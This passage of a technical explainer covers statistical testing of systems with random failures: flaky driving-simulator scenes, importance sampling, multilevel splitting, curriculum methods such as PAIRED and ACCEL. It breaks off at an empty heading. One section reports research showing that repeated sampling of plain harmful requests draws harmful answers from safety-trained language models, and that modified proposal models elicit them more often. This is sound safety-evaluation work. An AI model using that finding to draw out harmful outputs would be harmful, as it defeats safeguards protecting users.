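The problem remains when some scenes really are harder. Suppose 990 scenes fail 10% of the time and ten fail 50% of the time. If the tester runs each scene eight times and selects those that fail at least four times, the selection will include about six hard scenes and five ordinary ones, so nearly half of it will be ordinary scenes. Running these 11 scenes 20 more times each takes 220 runs, compared with 8,000 for the original search. If the tester then keeps only scenes that fail at least six of the 20 new runs, each hard scene has a 98% chance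 of being kept and each ordinary scene has about a 1% chance.

Graded scores have the same weakness. Suppose the gap between the car and the pedestrian averages 3 metres in every scene, with a standard deviation of 1 metre between runs. The smallest gap in 100 runs will be about half a metre. An evolutionary search that stores this score will keep using the scene as a parent, even though similar scenes are no closer to a collision than any others. The search may also reject a new scene with a true average gap of 2 metres because its measured gap is larger than the stored half-metre. Rerunning the current parents in each generation stops an old lucky score from influencing the search indefinitely. With ten parents and ten new scenes per generation, this doubles the number of runs.

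Noise can also distort comparisons between search methods. A method that tries more scenes has more chances to record a collision by chance, so it may seem to find more failures even if its scenes are no harder. A fair comparison requires rerunning each failure the same number of times, whichever method found it.

### Sets of hard prompts that don't reproduce

Developers of language models face this problem when they label prompts as hard based on a few sampled answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier claim by Chen, He and Zhao that some prompts are "unlearnable", meaning that a model occasionally answers them correctly but improves very little on them when trained with rewards from an automatic answer checker.

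Chakma and colleagues trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 1,023 mathematics problems, repeating the training with five random seeds. The supposedly unlearnable prompts improved about a third as fast as those labelled learnable. The slow learning was therefore real, but which prompts were in the slow set depended heavily on how the researchers built it.

They first sampled 128 answers to each problem from one fixed version of the model, and found 292 problems with a success rate of 10% or less. The original rule removes any problem that received no reward in at least one of the five training runs, which left 74 problems. Removing a problem only if it received no reward in all five runs left 228. Using just one training run left between 145 and 150, depending on the run. At least 116 of the 218 problems that the original rule removed were not impossible, because the model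 solved them at least once in a later evaluation with 128 answers per problem.

Sampling also makes the threshold unreliable. With eight answers per prompt, a measured success rate of 10% or less means that none were correct. A prompt with a true success rate of 20% has a 17% chance of getting no correct answers and wrongly counting as hard. If the true rate is 5%, the prompt has a 34% chance of getting at least one correct answer and wrongly counting as easier.

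To measure reproducibility, Chakma and colleagues compared two sets of hard prompts using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of prompts in both sets by the number in at least one. They estimated how the true success rates were distributed, then predicted the agreement between two independent evaluations of the same model:

| Answers per prompt | Predicted agreement | Prompts in common, if each set has 100 |
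|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 90 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93 |
| 242 | 0.90 | 95 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | 97 |

The last two rows go beyond the 128 answers used to fit the prediction. The researchers fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 answers before collecting the data, and both measurements fell within the expected range. Reaching an agreement of 0.90 on the 1,023 problems would take about 248,000 answers, compared with about 8,200 at eight answers per problem. These numbers would differ for another model or dataset, because they depend on how many prompts lie close to the threshold.

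Most of the disagreement came from sampling rather than differences between training runs. With 32 answers per prompt, agreement was 0.80 between two evaluations of the same model and 0.75 between evaluations of separately trained models. Testers can improve reproducibility without more computing by pooling their answers. When Chakma and colleagues calculated one success rate from all 128 answers, agreement was 0.88. When they split the answers into four groups of 32 and kept only prompts that counted as hard in every group, agreement was only 0.79, because each extra group gave a borderline prompt another chance to be excluded.

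An unreliable set of hard prompts doesn't necessarily make training worse. Chakma and colleagues compared two rules for removing prompts, one of which removed more than five times as much usable training signal as the other. The resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size precisely. There is stronger evidence that eight or 16 answers are too few to label an individual prompt as unlearnable.

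### How many runs to make

A few runs give only a rough estimate of a scene's failure rate. If a scene fails four times out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 16% to 84%. If it passes ten times out of ten, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the same confidence level. These intervals are valid only if the tester did not choose the scene because of those runs. The intervals for the five unlucky scenes in the earlier example would all exclude the true rate of 10%, so testers should calculate intervals from the fresh runs only.

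The number of runs needed depends on the difference that matters. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a scene fails 10% or 30% of the time. They accept a 5% chance of choosing 30% when the truth is 10%, and a 10% chance of the opposite mistake. The smallest fixed test has 33 runs, and the engineer concludes that the rate is 30% if at least seven fail. The binomial distribution gives these error rates:

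- If the true rate is 10%, at least seven runs fail with probability 4.2%.
- If the true rate is 30%, six or fewer fail with probability 9.4%.

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per CARLA scenario. At that speed, 33 runs of one scene take about seven hours, so this many repeats is practical only for selected scenes. Testing many scenes also requires stricter error levels, because the 33-run test would raise about 42 false alarms across 1,000 scenes that each fail 10% of the time. Lowering both error levels to 1% takes about 90 runs per scene.

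Comparing two versions of a policy takes more runs because both failure rates are unknown. To detect a change from 10% to 30% at the original error levels, an engineer needs about 70 runs of each version. A single failure by the new version in a scene the old one passed is therefore weak evidence that the update caused a fault.

A sequential test often needs fewer runs because it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The engineer starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every run:

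1. If the run fails, multiply the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, because a failure is three times as likely at a rate of 30% as at 10%.
2. If the run passes, multiply it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.
3. Stop and conclude that the rate is 30% if the ratio reaches 0.9/0.05 = 18.
4. Stop and conclude that it is 10% if the ratio falls to 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105.

The test ends after three failures in a row, which raise the ratio to 27, or nine passes in a row, which lower it to 0.104. If the true failure rate is 10% or 30%, the test takes roughly 15 to 20 runs on average, about half as many as the fixed test. Some tests last much longer, especially if the true rate is close to 20%, so the engineer should set a maximum number of runs in advance. The engineer must also use these stopping limits from the start. Checking an ordinary 33-run test after every run and stopping whenever the failure rate looks high would raise the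 false alarm rate above the stated 5%.

### Requiring several simulators to agree

Repeated runs in one simulator can't distinguish a fault in the policy from a consistent fault in the simulator. For example, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran the same lane-keeping network on a three-curve road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

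The MultiSim tool runs every new road in two simulators during an evolutionary search. It scores each road's hardness in each simulator and favours roads that are hard in both and have similar scores. The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems and counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three simulators. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator and 65% for separate searches in two simulators with the results merged afterwards. MultiSim's advantage over separate searches varied, and with one pair of simulators the separate searches found their first valid failure sooner.

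To avoid running every road twice, Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, and skipped those. The search then found its first valid failure in fewer runs, but it found about the same number of valid failures on average.

Requiring simulators to agree on a failure is a useful filter, but it can remove real failures. A fault that appears only on wet roads will be filtered out if one simulator models wet roads badly. Real failures can also be lost by chance. If a fault causes a failure in half of the runs in every simulator, one run in each of three simulators will produce three failures only one time in eight. Testers should therefore compare failure rates from several runs in each simulator, which multiplies the number of runs again. The simulators may also share a simplification that could make them all report a failure that would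 not happen on a road.

### Shrinking a failing test when runs are flaky

A long test can make it difficult to find the cause of a confirmed failure. One of the lift tests that Valle and colleagues describe covers a full day with thousands of passengers, although only a few may matter. Delta debugging removes the irrelevant parts automatically. It divides the input into pieces, tests each piece and the input without that piece, and keeps any smaller version that still fails. If no smaller version fails, it divides the input more finely and tries again. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

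Each of these decisions normally relies on one run. Suppose a failure happens 40% of the time, and the program removes a group of passengers who have nothing to do with it. The next run has a 60% chance of passing, and if it does, the program wrongly keeps those passengers as necessary to the failure. If a run fails for a different reason, the program may discard the passengers who caused the original failure.

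Valle and colleagues developed three versions for flaky systems. The first runs every reduced input several times, groups similar failures, and checks statistically that the original failure still occurs. This is reliable, but the repeated runs make it slow. The second tries reductions provisionally, saves intermediate results, and repeats runs only to confirm a reduction. The third also looks for moments when the system is stable and starts the reduced test from there, which avoids simulating the hours before the failure.

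The methods were tested on the lift program, where the variation came from the program's own random choices, and on a small mobile robot, where it came mainly from the simulator and the communication between software components. Debugging took less time with the two faster methods than with confirming every reduction. The shorter inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that could change the course of the run.

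A test that fails more reliably makes it easier to diagnose the failure and check whether a repair worked. If the original test fails in 40% of runs, an unrepaired system has a 22% chance of passing three times in a row. If a shorter version fails in 90% of runs, that chance is 0.1%. But the 90% applies only to the shorter version, so it can't replace the original failure rate in an estimate of how often the system fails in use.

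## Estimating how often a system fails from deliberately hard tests

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in dense fog in one of every 1,000 scenes a driving policy encounters in use. The car hits the pedestrian in half of those scenes and never fails elsewhere. Its failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, so random testing finds about one collision per 2,000 runs. If a tester instead runs 500 of these foggy scenes and 500 clear daytime scenes, about 250 runs will end in a collision. That is a failure rate of 25%, which is 500 times the rate in use.

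That share depends on which scenes the tester chose as well as on the car. With 900 foggy scenes and 100 clear ones, it would be 45% for the same car. The probability of the single most likely failure doesn't give the failure rate either, because many less likely failures can have a higher combined probability. Still, the 250 collisions provide far more information about the car than the one or none that 1,000 random runs would usually produce. Importance sampling uses them to estimate the failure rate, weighting each collision by the probability of its scene in real use divided by its probability in the test.

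### Weighting each failure

The failure rate in use, R, is the sum over all scenes of D(x)F(x), each scene's frequency in use times its failure probability. Let Q(x) be the scene's probability under the proposal distribution, from which the tester draws the hard tests. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

R = Σ D(x) · F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x) / Q(x)] · F(x)

The second sum is an average over scenes drawn from Q. The tester can therefore estimate R by drawing n scenes from Q and running each one once:

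R̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ, where w(x) = D(x) / Q(x)

Here yᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, and w(x) is the scene's weight. Each foggy scene has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The weights of the 250 collisions add up to 250 × 0.002 = 0.5, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.0005, the correct rate. The standard error is about 0.000027, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.00045 to 0.00055. Random testing would need about 670,000 runs for the same precision.

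The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals R, if Q(x) is above zero for every scene that can occur in use and make the system fail. For example, the tester can leave out rain if the car never fails in rain. The tester also doesn't need to repeat a scene whose result varies from run to run, because the average already includes that variation.

The tester has to know both probabilities in the weight. If foggy scenes are twice as common as the tester believes, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. Q(x) is easy to record when the tester draws scenes from a known distribution. An evolutionary search doesn't give the probability of choosing each scene, so testers can't convert the failures it finds into a rate.

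### Learning a proposal from earlier failures

According to Corso and colleagues, the proposal distribution with the smallest random error is proportional to D(x)√F(x), where D(x) is how common scene x is and F(x) is how often the system fails in it. If two scenes are equally common, one where the system always fails should therefore get twice as many runs as one where it fails a quarter of the time. The tester doesn't know F(x) in advance, so any practical method has to approximate this distribution.

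The cross-entropy method can learn such a proposal as well as search for failures. The tester starts close to D and again shifts each new batch towards the failures in the last one, or towards the 1% to 20% of runs closest to failure if too few failed. To learn a proposal, the tester also weights each selected scene x by D(x)/Q(x), where Q is the current proposal, and chooses the new proposal that makes the weighted scenes most probable.

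Without the weights, each new proposal would shift further towards the scenes that the previous one sampled most often. Suppose dense fog occurs in 1% of scenes. In a first batch of 1,000 scenes drawn from D, eight of the ten foggy scenes fail, and so do two of the other 990. Fog accounts for eight of the ten failures, so the second proposal puts it in 80% of scenes. At the same failure rates, a second batch of 1,000 would contain on average about 640 failures in fog and 0.4 elsewhere. Counting every failure equally would make the third proposal almost entirely foggy. With weights of 0.0125 in fog and 4.95 elsewhere, the weighted counts average about 8 and 2, so fog stays at 80%.

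That calculation holds only on average. In about two out of three such batches, no scene outside the fog would fail, and the update would remove those scenes from the proposal. Testers can reduce this risk by blending each new proposal with the previous one. Once the proposal is good enough, they can freeze it and estimate the failure rate from fresh runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones, and needs no formula for the proposal. For the driving policy, it could work as follows:

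1. Draw 1,000 scenes from D, run them, and sort them by miss distance.
2. Keep the 100 scenes closest to a collision. If the largest gap among them is 5 metres, the estimated chance of a gap that small is 0.1.
3. Copy these scenes at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy in small random steps, and undo any step that takes the gap above 5 metres. The rule for accepting steps also has to favour scenes that are common in use, so that the result resembles a sample from D with gaps below 5 metres.
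5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with smaller and smaller gaps until at least a tenth of the scenes are collisions, then multiply the shares.

Suppose the limits are 5, 2 and 0.8 metres, and 30% of the final scenes are collisions. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

If each copy takes ten random steps, every new level requires 10,000 runs, so this estimate takes 31,000. Random testing would find about nine collisions in that many runs, enough for a rough estimate. The method is more useful for much rarer failures. A rate of one in a billion would take nine levels and about 81,000 runs, while random testing would need about a billion runs to find one failure.

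Corso and colleagues note that splitting works better than the cross-entropy method for scenes with many settings. However, it needs a graded score that falls steadily as scenes get closer to a failure. If the car stops 20 metres short in every scene except a few where its camera cuts out, the program will probably discard the neighbours of those few scenes at the first level.

### Failures outside the proposal

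Suppose the car also fails in every scene with snow on its camera lens, and these scenes make up 0.0005 of the scenes the car meets in use. The true failure rate is then 0.001. The proposal contains only foggy and clear scenes, so the estimate is still 0.0005 and the 95% interval still runs from 0.00045 to 0.00055, which excludes the true rate. The interval measures only the chance variation among scenes that the proposal includes, so more runs would narrow it around the wrong value.

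A common safeguard, defensive sampling, draws a share λ of the runs from the deployment distribution:

Q_mix(x) = (1 − λ) · Q(x) + λ · D(x)

Every scene that occurs in use can now appear in the test, so the estimate is unbiased again. No weight can exceed 1/λ, which limits how much any single failure can affect the estimate.

But an unbiased estimate is only correct on average over many tests. With λ at 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 runs come from the deployment distribution, and the expected number of snowy scenes among them is 0.05. There is a 95% chance that the test contains none, and then the estimate stays near 0.0005. If one does appear, the system fails on it, and that failure has a weight of 10, so it adds 10/1,000 = 0.01 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.0105. The tester will therefore probably get either about half the true rate or more than ten times it.

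With this mixture, it takes about 60,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one snowy scene, compared with 6,000 for plain random testing. Defensive sampling is worth using because it prevents extreme weights, but it is slow to find the kinds of failure that the proposal leaves out.

### Early results on self-driving cars

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues noted that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety in ordinary simulated traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. The input they varied was the behaviour of the surrounding cars, which drove naturally most of the time but occasionally made a dangerous manoeuvre.

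Changing the traffic only occasionally also helps keep the weights stable. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios at every step, where each ratio is the natural probability of what happened divided by its probability in the test. If a driver would normally cut in with probability 0.001 and the tester raises this to 0.5, a cut-in contributes a factor of 0.002. Steps where the tester leaves the probabilities unchanged contribute a factor of 1. If the tester changed the probabilities at hundreds of steps, the product could vary greatly from one drive to the next.

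Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to train the cars around the test vehicle. They removed uneventful moments, which make up most of traffic, from the training data. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), training only on safety-critical data lets the test vehicle meet more rare events in less time. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic, and its estimates remained unbiased.

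According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the researchers focused on moving objects and road geometry, although they could extend the approach to conditions such as weather. The estimates are therefore unbiased for crashes in the simulated traffic, but if a car fails only when snow covers its camera and the simulator has no snow, they leave out those crashes.

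### Language models: varying the input

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the cross-entropy method to language models that almost always answer school mathematics questions correctly. "Five nines" means an accuracy of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. Random testing would need about ten million runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of one in a million.

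They varied the input by changing the names and numbers in nine question templates. Each template had about 100,000 equally likely versions. For each question, they took a majority vote over several sampled answers and counted a tie as a failure.

A few values caused most of the failures. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A proposal that favours such values finds failures quickly. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing. For a small Qwen model on another template, it needed 3.7 times fewer runs with votes over four answers and 16.4 times fewer with votes over 16. Voting over more answers removes occasional mistakes but leaves those that recur on particular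 questions, which a proposal can target more easily.

The method also distinguished models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On the same template, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for the Qwen model. These rates correspond to three nines of reliability (99.9%) rather than five (99.999%), and the researchers excluded combinations of model and template with too few observed failures. The method updates its proposal only from failures, so a batch without any leaves it unchanged. At five nines, a first batch of 1,000 questions would have a 1% chance of containing a failure. To reduce computing, the researchers resampled from 16 to 40 stored answers per question instead of generating new ones for each run, so the method's efficiency gains would be worth confirming with fresh answers.

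Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also varied the input but studied much rarer events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They estimated how often random input text made a model output one particular token. Their models always output the highest-scoring next token, so the input text was the only source of randomness.

Earlier methods searched for texts that make the network fail and used importance sampling to estimate how often it fails, but they often found no such texts and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the network's internal activations because activations, unlike text, can be changed in small steps. The method's random steps follow a statistical model fitted to real activations, so the estimate is biased where that model fits badly.

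The tests used networks with one, two and four layers, far smaller than the models people use. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better than the best competing method on the one- and four-layer networks and almost as well on the two-layer one. The competing method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone deciding whether a dangerous system is safe to release might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

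### Language models: varying the sampled output

A model can also fail on a familiar prompt because of an unlucky choice of tokens. For a fixed prompt x, the tester wants to estimate F(x), the share of sampled answers that would be failures. Even a tiny F(x) can matter. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability would occur about 2,500 times a day.

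In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests with no special wording to get around their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's single highest-scoring answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

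To sample fewer answers, the researchers used a proposal model, an altered version of the original that gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. They also mixed the original model into the proposal so that any answer the original could give remained possible. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

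The comparison is a weak check for the rarest outputs. The reference estimates came from 10,000 ordinary answers, and an output with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing among them. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a prompt could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An estimate of F(x) for one wording is therefore a poor substitute for R, which averages over everything users ask.

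Long answers make the weights less stable. If a proposal gives each token of a 200-token answer 3% less probability than the original model does, the answer's weight is (1/0.97)²⁰⁰, or about 440. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe how this can ruin an estimate. A proposal may produce many failures of one kind but make other kinds less likely than they should be. Most estimates will then be too low, but an occasional estimate will be far too high because it includes a rare sample of one of those other kinds.

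They trained proposal models to make a chosen event more likely while limiting the variation in the importance weights. They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and obtained a reference probability for each event independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training the proposal.

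Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in 100 million from one in 100,000, but not to tell whether an update has halved the rate.

Liu and colleagues avoid a proposal model altogether. Their weighted ensemble method samples every token from the original model but spends more of the budget on promising partial answers:

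1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N, and generate part of each one.
2. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, for example by using the model's internal activations.
3. Resample within each group, so that small groups gain copies and large groups lose some. Divide each group's total weight equally among its new members.
4. Continue generating and regrouping until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

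For example, suppose that four of 100 partial answers look promising. The promising group has a total weight of 0.04 and the other group has 0.96. If we resample each group to 50 answers, each promising answer has a weight of 0.04 / 50 = 0.0008. If five promising answers end in the event and none from the other group do, the estimated probability of the event is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups. Poor grouping makes it noisier, however, and a single estimate can be zero even when the event is possible. The method improved on ordinary sampling in their safety tests. It also lets testers reuse the same samples if they change the definition of the event, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may rarely produce answers that meet the new one.

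### A robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, on uneven ground. At each step, a program picked a bump or hollow from 10,000 combinations of distance, sideways position, radius and height. A trained network scored how risky each combination was, and the program picked high-scoring ones more often but made a small share of its picks uniformly at random.

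The 119,990 runs of the hard test gave an estimated failure rate of 0.000358, or about one failure in 2,800 ordinary runs. The same number of random runs would have produced about 43 failures. The hard test produced at least 681, since that many of its failing runs succeeded when the researchers repeated them with an improved policy. At least 0.57% of its runs therefore failed, about 16 times the estimated rate.

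The risk scores ranked the terrain but weren't accurate probabilities of failure. Inaccurate scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the weights depend on how often the program chose each piece of terrain, not on its risk score. The estimate applies to an even mixture of the 10,000 terrain combinations, which may differ from the ground a real robot would cross.

The same researchers tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. In 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.22% to 16.72%. They also reported the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread:

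n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all 50 trials had equal weights, n_eff would be 50. It was 12.44, so a few trials with large weights strongly influenced the result. A high n_eff would not have ruled out a missed kind of failure, because the formula only includes weights from scenes that were tested.

### When no test fails

Suppose a tester draws n scenes independently from the deployment distribution, and the system passes all of them. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

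p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n test runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 0.3% after 1,000 runs and 0.03% after 10,000. This holds only if the system stays the same throughout and the oracle catches every failure.

The 3/n bound does not apply to adaptive tests. If an adaptive search made 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound would be 0.03%. But if all those runs were in dense fog, a car that failed in every scene without fog would have produced the same results. Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem. If no run fails, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, however many kinds of scene the proposal distribution leaves out.

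A tester can still get a valid upper limit on the deployment failure rate R by mixing in random runs. If each run has an independent chance λ of being drawn from the deployment distribution, it fails with probability at least λR, however the search chooses the other runs. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on R is therefore about 3/(λn). With λ = 0.1, 10,000 runs without a failure give a limit of 0.3%, the same as 1,000 purely random runs.

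An unsuccessful search is more informative if the tester knows how often the search finds faults that exist. Testers can measure this by running the same search on copies of the system with deliberately added faults. Suppose it finds a certain kind of fault 90% of the time. If engineers initially thought the real system had a 50% chance of having that kind of fault, an unsuccessful search should reduce their estimate to about 9%. This is the probability that the fault exists, and it doesn't limit how often the system might fail for other reasons.

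## Choosing training environments at a useful difficulty

Developers can also use a policy's failures to improve it. If the driving policy often hits pedestrians who step out late in fog, developers can train it on more of those scenes. But a scene that is hard now may be easy after another million runs, so a fixed set of hard scenes goes out of date. Unsupervised environment design replaces the fixed set with a program called the teacher. The teacher sets the environment's free parameters based on the current performance of the policy being trained, which is called the student. Free parameters are the settings that developers leave open, such as the fog density and the time when a pedestrian steps out, or the positions of the walls in a maze. A level is one complete choice of these settings. The method is "unsupervised" because nobody has to label levels as easy or hard.

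### Four rules for choosing a level

Suppose the teacher must choose among the four levels below. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best return is the highest average reward that any policy could achieve, and regret is the best return minus the student's return. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate.

| Level | Best return | Student's return | Regret | Learnability |
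|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the coin toss, the student has to guess how a fair coin will land, so no policy can do better than 0.5.

Random selection, also called domain randomisation, chooses each level a quarter of the time. Half of the training then goes to the unsolvable level and the coin toss, where the student can't improve. Worst-case selection chooses the level with the lowest return, which is the unsolvable one. In the driving example, it would keep choosing scenarios where a pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop.

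Regret selection chooses the hard level, where the student has the most to gain. Learnability selection wrongly chooses the coin toss, because the success rate alone doesn't show whether the results vary because of the student or the environment. Without the coin toss, it would also choose the hard level. Learnability is easier to estimate in practice, because the teacher can estimate p by running the student, whereas regret also depends on the best return, which is usually unknown.

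### The minimax-regret guarantee

Regret selection comes with a theoretical guarantee. We can treat training as a game in which the teacher picks a level x to make the student's regret as large as possible, and the student picks a policy π to make that largest regret as small as possible:

min over π of max over x of Regret(π, x)

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain that if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the student must be able to solve every solvable level.

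For example, suppose returns are always between 0.8 and 1 on solved levels and between 0 and 0.1 on failed levels, and one policy solves every solvable level. That policy's regret is at most 0.2 on any level. A policy that always fails on even one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it can't be the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

The argument depends on four conditions:

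- The teacher maximises true regret, not an estimate of it.
- Training reaches an equilibrium. It may never do so, because each side keeps changing what the other should do.
- Every success returns more than any failure. In the example, the gap between success and failure (0.7) is also larger than the spread among successes (0.2).
- A single policy can solve every solvable level.

Even when all four hold, the guarantee doesn't account for how common each level is in use, so the student may not have the lowest possible failure rate.

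The condition about true regret is hard to meet because the teacher would need the best possible policy for each level. A program can compute the shortest path through a simple maze, but nobody can compute the best way to drive through every traffic scene. Practical methods therefore estimate regret, and they differ mainly in how.

### PAIRED

PAIRED, which dates from 2020, trains a second student, the antagonist, to stand in for the best policy:

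1. The teacher, which is itself a neural network, generates a level.
2. The student and the antagonist each run in it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The teacher learns to raise the estimated regret, and the student and the antagonist learn to raise their own returns.

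An unsolvable level scores 0 because the antagonist fails too. On the hard level, a strong antagonist succeeds at least once and the regret estimate is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is correct. But if the antagonist is no better than the student, it has only a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs, so the average estimate falls to 0.39. On the coin toss, the antagonist has a 94% chance of at least one lucky guess in four, which gives an average estimate of 0.44. PAIRED would then score the coin toss higher than the hard level, even though the coin toss has a true regret of 0.

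PAIRED also needs more computing because its antagonist requires separate runs. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, found that it took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as other methods. PAIRED's teacher also tends to generate levels that are too similar.

### Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) has no teacher network. It draws levels at random and keeps the useful ones:

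1. Generate some random levels, run the student in them and give each a score that estimates its regret.
2. Store the highest-scoring levels in a buffer, which might hold 4,000.
3. Draw levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those the student hasn't tried recently, whose scores may be out of date.
4. Train the student on these levels and update their scores.
5. Keep alternating between new levels and stored ones.

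Standard PLR also trains the student on the new random levels in step 1. Robust PLR uses runs on those levels only for scoring, and trains the student only on replayed levels. This is closer to the minimax game, in which the student trains only on levels the teacher has chosen, but it means the student doesn't learn from many of its runs.

PLR can only find hard levels that turn up by chance. ACCEL builds them gradually by adding an editing step:

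1. Fill the buffer with levels, often starting with very easy ones.
2. Replay and train on high-scoring levels, as in PLR.
3. Make small random changes to the replayed levels, such as adding a wall to a maze or raising the fog density from 0.60 to 0.65.
4. Run the student in the edited levels and store those with high scores.

As the student improves, easy levels score lower and harder edited versions replace them. ACCEL can therefore reach complicated levels that random generation would almost never produce, provided the scores favor levels of useful difficulty.

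### Errors in the regret estimates

PLR and ACCEL usually estimate regret from the student's value function, which predicts the return from any point in a run. There are two common scores:

- **Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC)** is the average of R_max − V over the steps of a run, where R_max is the student's highest return on that level so far and V is the predicted return at each step.
- **Positive value loss (PVL)** is the average of max(0, A) over the steps, where A is how much better the rest of the run went than the student had predicted.

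These scores can go wrong even on a level with a single decision. PVL is 1 − V if the student succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average is p(1 − V). When the prediction is accurate, V = p and the average PVL equals learnability, which is at most 0.25. But if the student always solves the level and predicts a return of only 0.7, PVL is 0.3, although there is nothing left to learn. MaxMC also gives this level 0.3, and it gives the coin toss 0.5 after one lucky guess.

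In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues tested whether such errors matter in practice. They used JaxNav, in which a simulated robot finds its way through a maze using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1 and calculated both scores for each level. True regret falls as the success rate rises, but both estimates tended to rise with it, with a correlation of 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL. The researchers suspect that the robot predicts its returns poorly because it sees only a small part of the maze.

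They also measured the levels that each method stored, averaged over training:

| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The levels stored by PLR and ACCEL were easier than random levels and about equally learnable. The student therefore trained mostly on levels it had already mastered.

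### Sampling for Learnability

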